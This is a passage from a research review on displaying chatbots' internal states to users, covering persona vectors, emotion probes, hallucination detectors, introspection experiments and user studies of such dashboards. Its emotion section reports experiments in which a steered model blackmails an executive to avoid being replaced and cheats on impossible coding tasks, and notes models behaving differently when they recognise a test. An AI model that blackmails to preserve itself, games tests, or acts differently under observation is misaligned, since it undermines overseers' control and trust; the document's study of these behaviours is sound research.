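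Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the sycophantic replies average (1.2, 0.4, −0.3) while the others average (0.2, 0.4, 0.7). Then v = (1, 0, −1), and the two averages score 1.5 and −0.5. A new reply with the activation (1.0, 2.0, 0.1) scores 0.9, which is 70 percent of the way from the ordinary average to the sycophantic one. A gauge could show this as "70", but that number is a position between the two averages, not a probability of sycophancy.

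The method needs fewer examples than a probe and no training. Its weakness is that one group of replies comes from a model instructed to flatter, so the vector may partly represent the presence of such an instruction, which ordinary users seldom give. Probes trained on planted cues about the user had a similar problem.

### Checking what the vector measures

A persona vector for sycophancy might actually measure politeness or enthusiasm. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes a test of whether the scores track a trait's intensity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ten instructions for each of ten intensities, and the researchers measured how closely the scores followed a straight line as the intensity rose. They also used this test to choose which layer to read, so the fit at that layer is probably a little better than it would be on new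 instructions.

Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on 53 traits. They called a trait natural if replies scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and barely changed with it, and steerable if replies scored lower without steering but gained at least 10 points with it. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. The largest gains were for exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. This is convenient for a dashboard, because users would want warnings about these three traits, whereas a gauge for resourcefulness would always be near its maximum.

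For the trait "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples, so the procedure produced no vector, although one taken from a fine-tuned variant of the model worked on the original. Developers of carefully trained chatbots may therefore find it hardest to build gauges for the most dangerous traits. The scores are approximate because gpt-oss-20b judged all the replies, including its own, and Zeng and colleagues compared it with another judge on only three traits.

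Both checks use another model to judge how a reply sounds. *Persona Vectors in Games* also measures what the chatbot does, such as how much money it shares with another player. This is useful because a chatbot can sound generous without sharing any money.

Persona vectors carry over only partly from one kind of text to another. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares vectors computed from descriptions, dialogues and narration in the model Apertus-8B. Vectors from different kinds of text had cosine similarities below 0.5. Those from dialogue had an average steering effect of 18.6 on dialogue but only 5.3 on narration, and the effects varied widely between prompts. A sycophancy gauge built from short question-and-answer exchanges could therefore miss flattery in a long story or report.

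None of these checks requires the network to represent itself as sycophantic. The vector separates flattering replies from other replies, which can be enough to predict flattery.

### The default assistant and other characters

A chatbot's usual manner is a character that developers train it to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model has moved from that character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. They averaged the activations for each role and for answers in the model's default character. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the average of the roles that the model fully played.

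The researchers found the same contrast when they looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. It ran from roles such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default assistant close to the consultants' end. Steering the models away from that end made them more likely to adopt another identity. When playing an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it said it came from São Paulo.

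In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. This happened in all three models, no matter which of three other AI models played the user.

A drift gauge has a problem similar to the one the wording baseline revealed for age and gender. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so the gauge would largely reflect what users had just written. It could still be informative, since few people know that confiding in a chatbot can change the character it plays.

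The axis also predicts harm only moderately well. Across 2,750 opening exchanges, the position of the first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the share of harmful answers to the next question, accounting for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harm, so a normal reading is more informative than an abnormal one.

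The assistant end of the axis may not represent the system itself. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards that end, the models increasingly described themselves as therapists and consultants, though they had no training as assistants. The axis seems to come from helpful human characters in the training text and to become associated with being an AI only later. *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds that some features barely active in ordinary assistant replies can still push a model towards storytelling and move it along a similar axis. A network may therefore distinguish the assistant from a played character with some of the same machinery it uses to distinguish an assistant's reply from a story. This is encouraging for the essay's fiction gauge, but it also suggests that the gauge would measure the kind of text.

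### States that work like emotions

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, where the researchers work. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the directions along which activations vary strongly in neutral text.

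In one of their tests, a user writes that she feels great because Tylenol has taken away all her pain, and asks how to get more. When the researchers changed the dose in her message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers just before the reply. Only one digit had changed and the message was still cheerful, so the reading must depend on what the dose means.

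Steering with these vectors changed the model's serious decisions. In one test, the model acted as a company's AI assistant and learned that another system would replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 5 percent of an activation's typical size raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering equally strongly towards "calm" lowered it to zero. On programming tasks with impossible requirements, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time when steered most strongly away from desperation and about 70 percent of the time when steered most strongly towards it.

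In one of the cheating transcripts, the steered model's writing showed no sign of desperation. This is the best argument so far for displaying an internal state that affects behaviour, because even a careful reader would have missed the state. However, the researchers created it artificially. Without steering, "desperate" readings were higher on versions of the blackmail scenario that produced more blackmail, but the comparison covered only six versions.

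The model represents these emotions for any speaker, not just the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other person in the dialogue. When they replaced the user and the assistant with two generic characters, they got nearly the same directions. They also trained a probe to detect a lasting mood. It did fairly well on invented dialogues like those in its training data, but in ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content. The emotion vectors change with the passage the model is reading or writing, so labelling them "mood" would be misleading.

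In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested more directly whose state a model acts on. Seven open models read descriptions of visits to two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". While a model processed the visits to one zone, the researchers pushed its activations in a pleasant or unpleasant direction. They stopped before the model chose a zone, and the text was identical in every condition. Five of the seven models clearly favored that zone more after a pleasant push and less after an unpleasant one.

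They then rewrote the visits so that a person called Maya made them. In the three models they tested, the effect was between 0.99 and 1.08 times as large as when the model was the visitor. Steering also changed what the models predicted for Sam, who had never been to either zone. When Maya and the model both visited the zones in one conversation, the model's own visits affected its choice somewhat more than Maya's did. But the models mostly treated the induced state as a quality of the place.

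### What the system knows

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models could often judge whether their own answers were true. The essay cites this work as evidence that some models may "know what they know". Researchers have since tried to read such knowledge from activations, and the most practical method does so while the chatbot is still writing.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations. Several open models wrote long factual answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for evidence of each detail. The probes then learned to estimate the probability that each token belongs to an invented detail. A second version also adjusts the language model slightly, which improves detection but can change what the model writes.

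The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each figure is the chance that the detector scores an invented detail (or a wrong maths solution) higher than a genuine detail (or a correct solution), so guessing would give 0.5. The comparison methods use only the model's uncertainty about its output.

| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Probe plus adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
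| Long medical answers (no training examples) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems (no training examples) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes generalized well to medicine and even to mathematics. But in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

On long answers, the better version catches about 70 percent of invented details if designers accept false alarms on 10 percent of genuine ones. At that setting, the display becomes more annoying as chatbots invent less, because a larger share of its warnings are false. Suppose an answer contains 40 names and dates. If ten are invented, the display will highlight about seven of them and three genuine ones. If only two are invented, it will highlight one or two of them and about four genuine ones.

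The labels were also imperfect. In a check with planted errors, the web-search procedure found 81 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 percent of unchanged details. Obeso and colleagues consider the detectors too unreliable for practical use. When they had models decline to answer whenever the probe gave a warning, reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

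These probes mostly detect a property of the text. A probe attached to one model detected another model's fabrications almost as well as its own model's, typically with a difference of 0.02 to 0.04. Probes on larger models did better, and text from larger models was harder to check. Both patterns suggest that a network detects dubious claims when it has learned enough about the subject, whoever wrote them.

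A network can also be confidently wrong. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Yi-Long Lu, 2026) separated whether an answer was correct from whether the model judged it correct. Four open models with up to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and films, then judged whether each answer was correct. The judgement usually matched the truth, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers could be detecting either. The informative cases were wrong answers that the model judged correct, such as 14 × 14 = 197, and right answers that it judged incorrect.

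In these cases, probes trained to detect correct answers in one subject and tested in the other matched the model's verdict in all eight comparisons. The verdict-related component carried over between subjects in every model, while the truth-related component did worse than chance. The test doesn't show how common such conflicts are, because it used only confident verdicts and only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. But a gauge labelled "accuracy" could well give its highest readings to mistakes the chatbot believes, so the label "The chatbot stands by this" would describe it better.

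Whether reading a model's activations works better than asking the model depends on the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares a reading of Qwen2-7B's activations with the probability the model gives that its answer is true. On three standard question sets, the model's probability scored 0.93 to 0.95 and the activations scored 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the model's probability scored only 0.48, while the activations scored 0.93. The activation method learns from labelled pairs of right and wrong answers, which are not available in a live conversation, so a dashboard may not have the same advantage.

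The confidence a chatbot states in words can be even less informative. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that one DeepSeek configuration was, on average, almost as confident in its hallucinated answers as in its correct ones. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe could tell when a chain of reasoning was working from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence reflected only whether the final answer looked plausible. The paper warns that even a probe that successfully reads such a state may not correctly predict what the model will do.

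### Deception and awareness of being tested

A false statement is deceptive only if the system in some sense takes it to be false. A truth probe by itself can't establish that, and it may not even detect lies reliably. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the others. They did poorly on sycophantic lies, and in cases where the system was told to play a dishonest person and so was expected to make false statements. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each. Better training data would therefore help with known kinds of lie, but users would most need warnings about kinds that nobody had anticipated.

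Yi-Long Lu's results suggest another way to detect deception. If a gauge can detect whether the chatbot accepts or rejects a claim, designers could look for claims that it asserts while its activations indicate rejection. This would match the meaning of deception more closely than a probe for false statements does. The method would need testing on lies that the model tells without instructions, and it would miss misleading answers made up entirely of true statements.

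Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail experiment, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. This behavioural evidence doesn't provide a direction that a gauge could read. A probe trained to separate test prompts from real conversations would also need a strict wording baseline, since artificial scenarios have a recognisable style. Such a reading would mainly interest safety testers, who need to know whether good behaviour in a test will continue outside it.

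### What the chatbot reports about its own state

The most relevant experiments test whether a chatbot can notice a change in its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a model's activations for text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control text. He added the difference to the model's activations during a conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and identified it as "all caps" before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

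Such successes are the exception. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20 percent of injected concepts, with almost no false alarms. They found that detection is strongest when a model plays its trained assistant character, and they attribute the ability largely to training after pretraining. They also cite an experiment in which a little fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5 percent and correct identification to 71.2 percent, on concepts not seen in training. Developers could therefore train chatbots to report interference, though reporting ordinary sycophancy accurately is a different skill.

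*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify what had been injected. In those cases, they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. This fits the false reports of tampering that Singh and colleagues got with unusual prompts. A warning that "something is off" would do little to help a user who wants to know whether the chatbot is flattering her.

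A model's activations sometimes contain a signal that its answer leaves out. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default the model denied any injection, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. After the model had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Self-reports that depend this much on what the model has just read are a poor basis for a gauge.

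Berg and Kaiser observed a similar gap between report and behaviour. They gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that cancelled any steering, without explaining what the steering did. The model used it on about 35 percent of turns under strong negative steering, 7 percent under steering in random directions, and 4 to 5 percent under positive steering. In one turn, it wrote that it had no personal experiences and also used the tool. The statement and the tool use don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can act on an internal state without experiencing anything. But a user who asked this model how things were going would have learned nothing about the state that was affecting its behaviour.

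### Which readings are fit to display

Highlights on names, dates and citations that may be invented are the best candidate to show users. Users can check these details, and the highlights have worked on subjects that were not in the probe's training data. Designers should present the highlights as suggestions to look something up. They should not mark the remaining text as verified, because the probe would miss about three in ten invented details.

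The distance from the default assistant could be worth showing in long personal conversations, to tell users that the chatbot has left its usual role. It should not appear as a danger level, because it only weakly predicts harmful answers. A sycophancy gauge is still experimental. Steering shows that the direction affects how flattering a reply sounds, but a gauge also has to be accurate when nobody has told the chatbot to flatter. Designers could test this by asking the same question again without the user's stated opinion and checking whether the answer changes more when the gauge is high.

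Emotion readings have the strongest evidence of influence on behaviour. However, a user who sees "desperate" will think the chatbot is suffering, when the reading describes the passage it is writing. Gauges for deception or awareness of being tested are not ready for the public.

The best of these readings has stronger support than readings of the user model. The detector for invented details scored as well on medical questions as on its own kind of test, whereas user probes trained on planted cues did far worse on conversations without them. This is partly because researchers can check whether a citation exists but can only infer what a chatbot assumes about a user. There is good evidence that steering either model changes behaviour, and for emotions this evidence extends to a leading commercial chatbot.

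The term "user model" is more accurate than "self-model". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes could distinguish a user's wealth from a neighbour's, so those networks represent the user separately from other people. By contrast, the directions for emotions apply to whichever character is speaking, and a probe for invented facts also works on text from another model. On a dashboard, most readings of the chatbot's self-model would therefore be better labelled "this reply" than "this chatbot".

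## User studies of chatbots that display their internal state

User studies of dashboards have looked at whether people like the display, trust the chatbot more, better understand what it will do, and make better decisions. A good result on one of these doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A user can enjoy watching a gauge without learning anything from it, and trusting the chatbot more does harm if it is wrong.

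### TalkTuner, a display of the user model

Chen and colleagues built their dashboard, TalkTuner, around LLaMa2Chat-13B and the probes they had trained on it. An ordinary chat window is on the right, and a panel on the left lists the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which all start as "unknown". As the user writes, the panel updates each one to the most likely category, with a percentage. A drop-down menu shows the other categories.

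In the full version, users can also "pin" a category. Arrows beside "male," for example, set it to 100 or 0 percent. The software then steers the chatbot and regenerates the answer, so a woman can see roughly what the chatbot would have told her if it had assumed she was a man.

Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner with 11 women and 8 men. All 19 had degrees, nine of them doctorates, and 16 were students or researchers. Each participant asked for advice on a party outfit, a holiday and an exercise plan. They used the plain chatbot for one task, the chatbot with readings for another, and the chatbot with readings and controls for the third. They thought aloud as they worked, filled in questionnaires after the plain and full versions, and gave an interview at the end. The researchers randomised the tasks but do not mention randomising the order of the interfaces. If everyone used the full version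 last, practice or novelty could explain some of its appeal. The study was meant to collect reactions and design ideas, and the researchers did not score the resulting outfits, holidays or exercise plans.

After six turns of conversation, the panel's readings for age, gender and education matched what participants said about themselves 78 percent of the time. Eight people were surprised that the chatbot had a user model or that it was so accurate. But this group was easy to guess, because everyone was in the top education category and everyone, except possibly the two participants over 35, was an "adult" (18 to 64). A panel that always showed "adult, college, female" would have been correct about 100 percent of the time on age and education and 58 percent on gender, or 86 percent on average. The 78 percent figure is therefore not evidence that the panel could tell these participants apart,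 though the comparison is rough because that figure covers only the people who talked for six turns.

Over all turns, including the early ones, accuracy was 70.4 percent for men and 58.6 percent for women. Only six women had conversations of more than four turns, and the probes misclassified three of them, so the dashboard showed them as "male". One had asked for ideas for camping, one had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and one had written "I don't own any dresses". Chen and colleagues warn that the gap may not be statistically significant, and with so few people it could easily be chance. The individual errors are more interesting than the gap because they follow familiar stereotypes, but they don't show whether the chatbot itself represented these women as men or only the probe was wrong.

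The dashboard showed one man as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him. Although he wasn't female, the dashboard had apparently shown correctly what the chatbot assumed about him. Chen and colleagues saw this several times. The 78 percent figure counts such readings as errors.

### What people did with the controls

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, mostly by changing a setting and comparing the results. The man who had been offered dresses asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, then set his socioeconomic status to "low" and got an eight-day itinerary. The researchers had not anticipated this kind of bias. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile". Three other participants found that the chatbot gave more detailed answers to a "man".

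These discoveries are weak evidence about the chatbot. Each compares only two answers, and chatbots often answer the same question differently on a second attempt. TalkTuner could have shown how much of a change was due to chance by regenerating the answer several times with the same settings. Pinning may also push the activations further than an ordinary conversation would. The two days cut from the Maldives trip are therefore a reason to test how the chatbot treats poorer travellers, but they don't prove that it treats them differently.

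Participants made these discoveries without being told to look for bias. They invented small experiments, ran them in seconds and drew sensible conclusions. They could have done this with the plain chatbot only if they had thought to change their own identity in the prompt. Five participants compared the controls with writing prompts and preferred the controls because they were simpler. However, the study had no condition in which people corrected the chatbot by typing. *DimSteer* (2026) includes that comparison for a writing tool. Its 16 participants used both sliders that steer activations and ordinary written instructions, but the study examines effort, the sense of control and preference.

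Not everyone wanted the bias removed. The man who was offered dresses would have been happy with a stereotypical answer for a man. Chen and colleagues suggest giving users like him control over the chatbot's assumptions instead of automatically removing every difference between groups.

### Liking and trust

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants in the TalkTuner study rated their wish to see the user model in future at 6.11 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00. They were also significantly more willing to use the full version again than the plain chatbot.

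Participants who liked the panel were not always comfortable with it. Five said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven had privacy concerns. Six said the panel could be unpleasant, particularly when it was wrong. One imagined how a person with little money would feel about having to set their own status to "low". Some of these people still wanted the panel. One woman said that if the user model was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to ...".

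Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately the panel described them. An accurate description of the user makes the answer more likely to suit her, but it is little evidence that the answer is true. For example, a panel can correctly show "adult, female" beside an exercise plan that would injure her. Trust also fell when participants found stereotypes, which seems a better reason to change how much they trust the chatbot.

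### A forecast of a chatbot's character

Karny and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tested a display of the system model for people who design their own chatbots, as millions do on companion services such as Character.AI. The designer writes instructions that define the chatbot's character, and the software uses persona vectors to forecast eight traits before the chatbot says anything. The forecast appears as a sunburst, a circular chart in which a longer wedge means a stronger trait. Desirable traits such as empathy are green, harmful ones such as sycophancy are red, and neutral ones such as formality are grey. Each trait has a label for each end of its scale, such as "sycophantic" and "honest".

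The team recruited 80 people in the United States through the website Prolific and randomly assigned 42 of them to see the chart. All 80 wrote instructions for a companion that would give emotional support and predicted, from 0 to 10, how strongly it would show each trait. They then had ten minutes to chat with it, and could revise the instructions.

Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 labels the researchers analysed. (The researchers left out "toxic" because no one's instructions produced a score for it.) People expected their companions to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues see this as the main reason designers need such a display.

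But the study compared people's expectations with their chatbots' activations. Nobody rated what the chatbots wrote, so the study can't show that people were wrong about how their chatbots would act. The scores are also imperfect forecasts. The team tested them on instructions written to express each trait at five intensities. The intended intensity explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the scores for five of the traits, but only 56 to 57 percent for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34 percent for hallucination.

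The designers' ratings and the measured scores are also in different units. Suppose a designer gives her chatbot 8 out of 10 for honesty, where 5 is neutral. The researchers convert this to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest score they obtained with instructions written to make the chatbot as honest as possible. The designer had no way of knowing this, so she could understand her chatbot well and still be counted as having misjudged it. A single error could also count twice, since "honest" and "sycophantic" are two ends of the same scale.

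The correlations don't depend on the units, and by this measure the participants' predictions look much better. For all 15 labels, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have written instructions that scored higher on it. The correlation for empathy was 0.68. People evidently had a fair idea of which instructions would produce a warmer companion.

The table compares the two groups after they had used the chatbot. The first two rows are ratings from 1 to 7.

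| Measure | Without the chart | With the chart | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot | 5.13 | 5.60 | 0.042 |
| Reached the character they wanted | 5.97 | 6.21 | 0.315 |
| Versions of the instructions written | 1.58 | 1.64 | 0.783 |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 9.13 | 8.19 | 0.452 |

Of the ten questionnaire comparisons, only trust differed significantly between the groups (p < 0.05), and that result is fragile. The researchers had also asked about trust before anyone saw the chart, and the change from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437), so part of the gap may have existed from the start. Also, if the chart had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result.

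The chart did not lead people to revise their instructions more often or make them more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, and the finished companions had similar trait scores in both groups. Yet those who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for the chart to make much difference, since almost any sensible instructions produce an acceptable companion for emotional support. The low number of revisions supports this, as most people seem to have been satisfied with their first version.

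One participant's comment shows how the chart might help in a harder task. The participant had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot would not prioritize either, and then received false information from the chatbot. A designer who took that forecast seriously would have rewritten the instructions before chatting.

### Do people understand the chatbot or the chart?

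The same team's larger follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested whether a display improves understanding. Each of the 246 participants had two ten-minute conversations, one with a helpful assistant and one with a character willing to play any role. No one saw a display in the first conversation. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see no display, a fixed sunburst computed from the chatbot's instructions, or a sunburst that changed after every message, alongside a graph of each trait's history.

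After each conversation, participants rated six traits, and the researchers measured how far the ratings were from the average activation scores. People who saw either a fixed or a changing display came closer than people who saw none, by 0.36 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 64 percent of people with a display did better than the average person without one. People with the changing display came closer than those with the fixed one, by 0.32 standard deviations.

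The display showed participants the same scores that the researchers used to grade their ratings, and the question asked them to "rate the activation level" of each trait. The team replies that participants couldn't simply copy a number because they had to judge the whole conversation, but someone with a graph of a trait's history can estimate its average by eye without thinking about the chatbot. The experiment shows that ordinary people can read the chart and remember it, but not that they can predict what the chatbot will write.

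One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The activation score for empathy was negative on every turn, so the researchers counted the rating as the largest possible error on that trait. They acknowledge that the replies read as supportive on the surface. The participant had looked at the display and decided to rely on the text instead. The participant may have been right about the replies' empathy, in which case the display was wrong.

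Another case suggests that the gauge was accurate. A participant with the fixed display saw a forecast of very mild empathy but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1. The running score, which is computed from the chatbot's activations, had dropped to about −0.5 after a change of topic. The participant could not see this score, so the rating agreed with it independently. If people who never saw the scores rated the replies in every conversation, their ratings would show which of the two cases is typical.

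The follow-up also complicates the earlier result on trust. People without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot (by 0.41 points out of 7) and trusted it more (by 0.27 points). The groups with a display showed no significant increase in either. The team concludes that the display restrains overconfidence. That would be a real benefit, but an increase in only one group does not by itself establish a difference between the groups. In the first study, people saw a forecast for a companion they had designed themselves, while in the second they watched a stranger's chatbot change from turn to turn. The first experience could plausibly have been reassuring and the second sobering.

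### Explanations that raise confidence more than accuracy

Research from before chatbots displayed their internal state already gave reasons to be wary of reassuring displays. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people waiting at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed if they were given no reason, and 93 percent agreed if they were given the empty reason "because I have to make copies", almost as many as with a real reason. When the request was for twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference, presumably because people had more cause to think about it. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea with an app that recommends meals. In their small laboratory study of 30 people, explanations that contained no information produced about as much trust as real ones.

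Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured decisions as well as attitudes. In preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model simple enough to write on one line. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction and others saw only the prediction. Seeing the calculation helped people predict the output of a model with few inputs. It did not make them follow the model's good predictions more closely, and it made them worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much to look at.

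Chatbots make the problem harder because their text is already persuasive. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and a chatbot's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw the chatbot's uncertainty as a single bar for the whole answer, another as a diagram with a figure for each step of the reasoning, and a third as red shading on individual words. A fourth group saw no uncertainty display. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

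Shaded words raised people's agreement with the chatbot from 67 to 73 percent. With the diagram, people opened links for 32 percent of questions instead of 56 percent and searched the web for 25 percent instead of 34 percent, although they were less confident in their own answers. None of the displays improved the accuracy of those answers, which was 66 percent without a display and between 62 and 65 percent with one. The researchers point out that a chatbot's estimate of its own uncertainty is often too low when its answer is wrong, so the displays may have contained little useful information. With 48 people in each group, the study could also have missed an accuracy gain of a few percentage points.

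The experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* comes closest to testing false readings. Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most also saw a signal of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. The signal affected people's judgement about as much as the answer's correctness did. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw a high-confidence signal rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average, and people who saw a low-confidence signal rated it at 3.62. Among the same participants, correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62.

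Both effects were small. When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the differences between kinds of indicator disappeared, and trust in chatbots that had been wrong fell by about 1.4 points out of 5. However, participants had no decisions to make and each saw only one answer, so the experiment can't show how people would act on a label over weeks of use.

Explanations sometimes improve both confidence and accuracy. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how much to trust someone or something, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations increased accuracy by 29 percent and confidence by 25 percent. But if the explanations usually support the right answer, people will answer more accurately by following them, whether or not they understand them. To test whether people can tell good information from bad, researchers have to show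 them both.

### A trial of better decisions

The evidence consistently supports only one of these four outcomes, that users like displays of a chatbot's internal state. The two MIT studies had conflicting results on trust. People can learn to read the displays, but no one has shown that this helps them predict the chatbot's replies. None of these studies of activation displays measured decision quality.

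A trial could do so by having each participant choose savings plans for 12 invented clients, each described on a card. One might be a 45-year-old teacher who writes in slang and wants to start saving. The researchers would record each client's opening message and the chatbot's reply in advance, so that every participant sees the same text. Participants could then ask further questions, correct the chatbot or search the web before choosing one of four plans. They would earn a bonus for choosing the plan that financial advisers had agreed beforehand was best for that client.

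In six of the 12 cases, the chatbot would be right about the client. In the other six, it would make a wrong assumption, such as mistaking the teacher for a teenager, and its reply would favour an unsuitable plan. To establish what the chatbot assumed, the researchers would ask it repeated follow-up questions, as Choi and colleagues did to measure revealed beliefs, rather than rely on the probe under test.

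Participants would be randomly assigned to one of five groups:

| Group | What participants see beside the chat | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Nothing | Shows how well people decide without help |
| Reminder | A fixed notice that the chatbot may have the client wrong | Shows whether a prompt to think is enough |
| Verified readings | The chatbot's assumptions, as established from its answers | Shows the most that a display could achieve |
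| Probe readings | A probe's output, including its mistakes | Shows whether current technology is good enough |
| False readings | The same panel with readings from other clients' conversations | Shows whether the content matters, and what a broken gauge costs |

The trial includes verified readings because a failure would otherwise be hard to interpret. If even correct readings don't improve decisions, a better probe won't help. If correct readings improve decisions but the probe's readings don't, the problem is the probe.

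False readings should be unrelated to the chatbot's assumptions. If they were always the opposite, an attentive participant could learn to reverse them and work out what the chatbot assumed. If people like and trust the false panel as much as the verified one, those ratings are reactions to having a panel, much like the reactions to an empty explanation. Because the clients are invented, no one would lose savings through a bad choice, but the researchers would still have to tell participants afterwards that the readings were false.

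The main result should be how often people make the best choice, reported separately for when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong, because a display can help in one case and hurt in the other. *When Should I Trust This?* cites a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

The display's value depends on how often the chatbot is wrong about people in ordinary use. Suppose the display raises the share of best choices from 40 to 60 percent when the chatbot is wrong about the user, and lowers it from 85 to 80 percent when the chatbot is right. In a trial with equal numbers of both cases, the display would raise the share by an average of 7.5 percentage points. If the chatbot is wrong about only one user in ten, the display would lower the share by 2.5 points (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 ×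 5 = −2.5).

The trial should measure participants' understanding separately, by testing it against the chatbot's behaviour. Before some replies, participants could see two candidates and pick the one they expect the chatbot to send. Their picks would be scored against the actual reply, so they could not do well just by copying a number from the panel.

Detecting a difference of five points between two groups, say from 60 to 65 percent, would take about 400 people per group, or 2,000 in all. This assumes the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, the figure Villavicencio and colleagues used to plan their study. The total is roughly eight times the number of people in the MIT follow-up, but less than half the number who looked at the screenshots.

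A single session would still not show how participants use the panel once the novelty has worn off. The researchers could invite the group with verified readings back every week for a month and replace some of the readings with false ones in the last session. Participants who had kept checking the panel against the chatbot's replies should notice that something was wrong, while those who had come to rely on the panel would choose the wrong plan.

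## Privacy: inference tests, existing profile pages and the law

Chen and colleagues report that seven of TalkTuner's 19 participants worried about privacy, and three of them feared targeted advertising. One participant expected a chatbot to eventually know far more than the four traits on the dashboard, but added that "you wouldn't know if the dashboard wasn't available".

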